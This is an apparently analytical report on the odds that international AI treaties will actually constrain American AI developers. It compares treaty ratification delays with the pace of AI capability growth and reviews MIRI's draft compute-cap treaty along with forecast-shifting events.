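| Question | Date of forecast | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
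|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have signed | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both are parties | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are parties | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |

Dividing the October 2024 figures for "party" by those for "signed" gives 57% for 2030 and just over half for the later years. These ratios roughly measure how likely the forecasters think a signed treaty is to become binding on both countries. The equivalent figure in the US-China case above is 27%. Using 57% instead would raise the chance of a constraint on American developers from 11% to 24%.

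The lower figure is still the better guide for a compute cap. The Metaculus questions cover any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development, and the Senate would approve a treaty on exchanging information far more easily than one capping compute. Only 19 people had answered the question on signing, and the two sets of forecasts date from different months. By August 2025 the forecasts on becoming a party had fallen to 16% for 2030 and 25% for 2035, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. All these forecasts predate the AI talks of autumn 2026.

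Forecasters were much less optimistic about a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October 2025, 48 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021) gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a ban before 2031. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) used Metaculus's professional forecasters to judge a narrower question, which was whether particular confidence-building measures between the United States and China on AI and nuclear weapons might work.

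Expert surveys have focused more on the danger of AI than on treaties. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. This concern may help explain why a government would sign a treaty, but it does not help predict whether its legislature would act on it.

### Years to ratify against months to double

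METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

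At that rate, ordinary treaty delays are very long:

| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to leave an American nuclear arms treaty | 6 months | 3 times |
| From a signature in mid-2027 to the January 2029 handover | 18 months | 32 times |
| Opening of the cybercrime convention to its entry into force | 31 months | About 390 times |
| American signature to ratification, Chemical Weapons Convention | 51 months | About 18,000 times |

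The last rows are not predictions, since no one knows whether the trend will hold that long. But it is plausible to extend it by 18 months. Models with horizons 32 times longer could finish work that takes a skilled person about five months, and they would exist before the second president to deal with the treaty took office.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so horizons would grow by a factor of about 23 to 47 over 18 months. The horizons were much less certain than the doubling time, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, that shift equals a little over four months of progress, so it hardly affects the comparison with treaty delays.

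AI progress may also be speeding up. METR examined AI research at one company, Anthropic, and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies that superintelligence, or AI far better than people at every mental task, will arrive within a year. In that case, the systems that a treaty was meant to prevent might already exist when countries sign it in 2027.

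Delay also weakens a cap on training compute, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a cap of 10^26 operations takes 18 months to take effect, developers could by then stay within the cap and train models as capable as those that needed 5 × 10^26 operations at signature. After 51 months, the time the Chemical Weapons Convention took to enter into force, they could match models that had needed about 100 times the cap.

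The five links leave this out because they cover only whether a rule exists by the end of 2032. If there were an even chance that the US-China cap arrived in time to matter, its 11% estimate would fall to about 6%. Faster progress might also frighten governments into acting sooner, though perhaps it would speed up signing more than ratifying, as happened with the convention against financing terrorism after the September 2001 attacks.

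### Draft treaties on advanced AI

Some researchers have already written the kind of treaty imagined in the US-China case. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, borrowing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which gives the full text, with fifteen articles and a commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction.

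The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which some published models had already passed in 2025. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs above 10^22 in advance. Each government would have to prohibit such runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", so the draft explicitly covers private companies, while the Council of Europe's convention is vague about them.

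**Entry into force.** None of the fifteen articles specifies how governments ratify the agreement or when it takes effect, although several deadlines run from the date it does. This is the largest gap for anyone forecasting the draft's chances. The two governments could add a provision for definitive signature, provisional application or ordinary ratification, and the choice could change the delay by years. As a precedent, the draft's commentary cites START I, a nuclear treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 but that took effect only in 1994.

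**Verification.** Within 120 days of entry into force, each country would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025). It would have to move them into declared facilities and give the agreement's technical body a register of them, updated every 90 days. Countries would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. But these inspections would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services and on whistleblowers to detect violations when inspections are blocked.

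A country could leave the treaty Scher and colleagues propose on the same grounds as under the ABM Treaty, but with twelve months' notice instead of six. At the current pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow tenfold in that time. During the notice period, the country would have to ship its large chip clusters abroad or permanently disable them, and it could still face sabotage or military strikes if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they found no precedent for withdrawal terms this strict. These terms would make leaving much harder, which should help the treaty survive a change of government, but they would also worry the senators who had to approve it.

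The draft would be unlikely to win American ratification but likely to pass the later links. If the chances are 15% for American ratification, 90% for the law, 80% for enforcement and 90% for survival, the chance that it constrains American developers is just under 10%. That is slightly lower than for the simpler cap, but the constraint would be much stricter. Congress would also have to fund it, which would give the House of Representatives a say as well as the Senate. The commentary suggests that the government could take over private chips under its power to acquire property for public use, which requires compensation.

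Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist and propose building up to limits in stages: a joint declaration, secure communication channels between officials, advance notice of large training runs, and finally the limits themselves. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. A companion text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It*, states that its writers are not experts in international law and that they expect governments to spread the provisions over several treaties.

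### What should change the estimates

The table shows how much particular events would change the chance that each treaty constrains developers, with the other links held constant. These figures are also estimates.

| Event | Link that changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A president sends the Council of Europe convention to the Senate | Ratification, from 6% to 50% | 0.3% to 3% |
| Washington cancels its signature on the convention | Signature, from 90% to 0% | 0.3% to 0% |
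| The Swiss draft law, due for consultation by the end of 2026, covers developers of general-purpose models | Law, from 25% to 60% | 15% to 36% |
| The Swiss draft leaves developers to voluntary measures | Law, from 25% to 5% | 15% to 3% |
| After signing, the United States and China let each other's engineers inspect a data centre | Ratification, from 30% to 40%, and enforcement, from 70% to 80% | 11% to 17% |
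| Both parties' candidates endorse the US-China treaty in 2028 | Survival, from 80% to 95% | 11% to 13% |
| Thirty-four senators declare against the US-China treaty | Ratification, from 30% to 5% | 11% to 2% |

Some other developments would justify a smaller change to the estimate. *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. Signing it and starting to use it would be modest evidence that they can carry out what they announce. A warning passed through the AI channel after a real incident would be better evidence, because one government would have had to admit something embarrassing.

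New signatures on the Council of Europe convention from countries without large AI developers should barely change a forecast of real limits on developers. Another summit declaration should also barely change it, unless the declaration names a regulator or a date for a bill. When a government publishes a bill, the exemptions for research and security and the size of the fine are worth reading first.

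If Congress overrode the state AI laws and did not replace them, the chance that American developers face a constraint without the convention would fall from 80% to almost nothing. The signature's predictive value would then rise about fivefold, to 0.3 points. This increase would be misleading because the companies would have fewer rules to obey.
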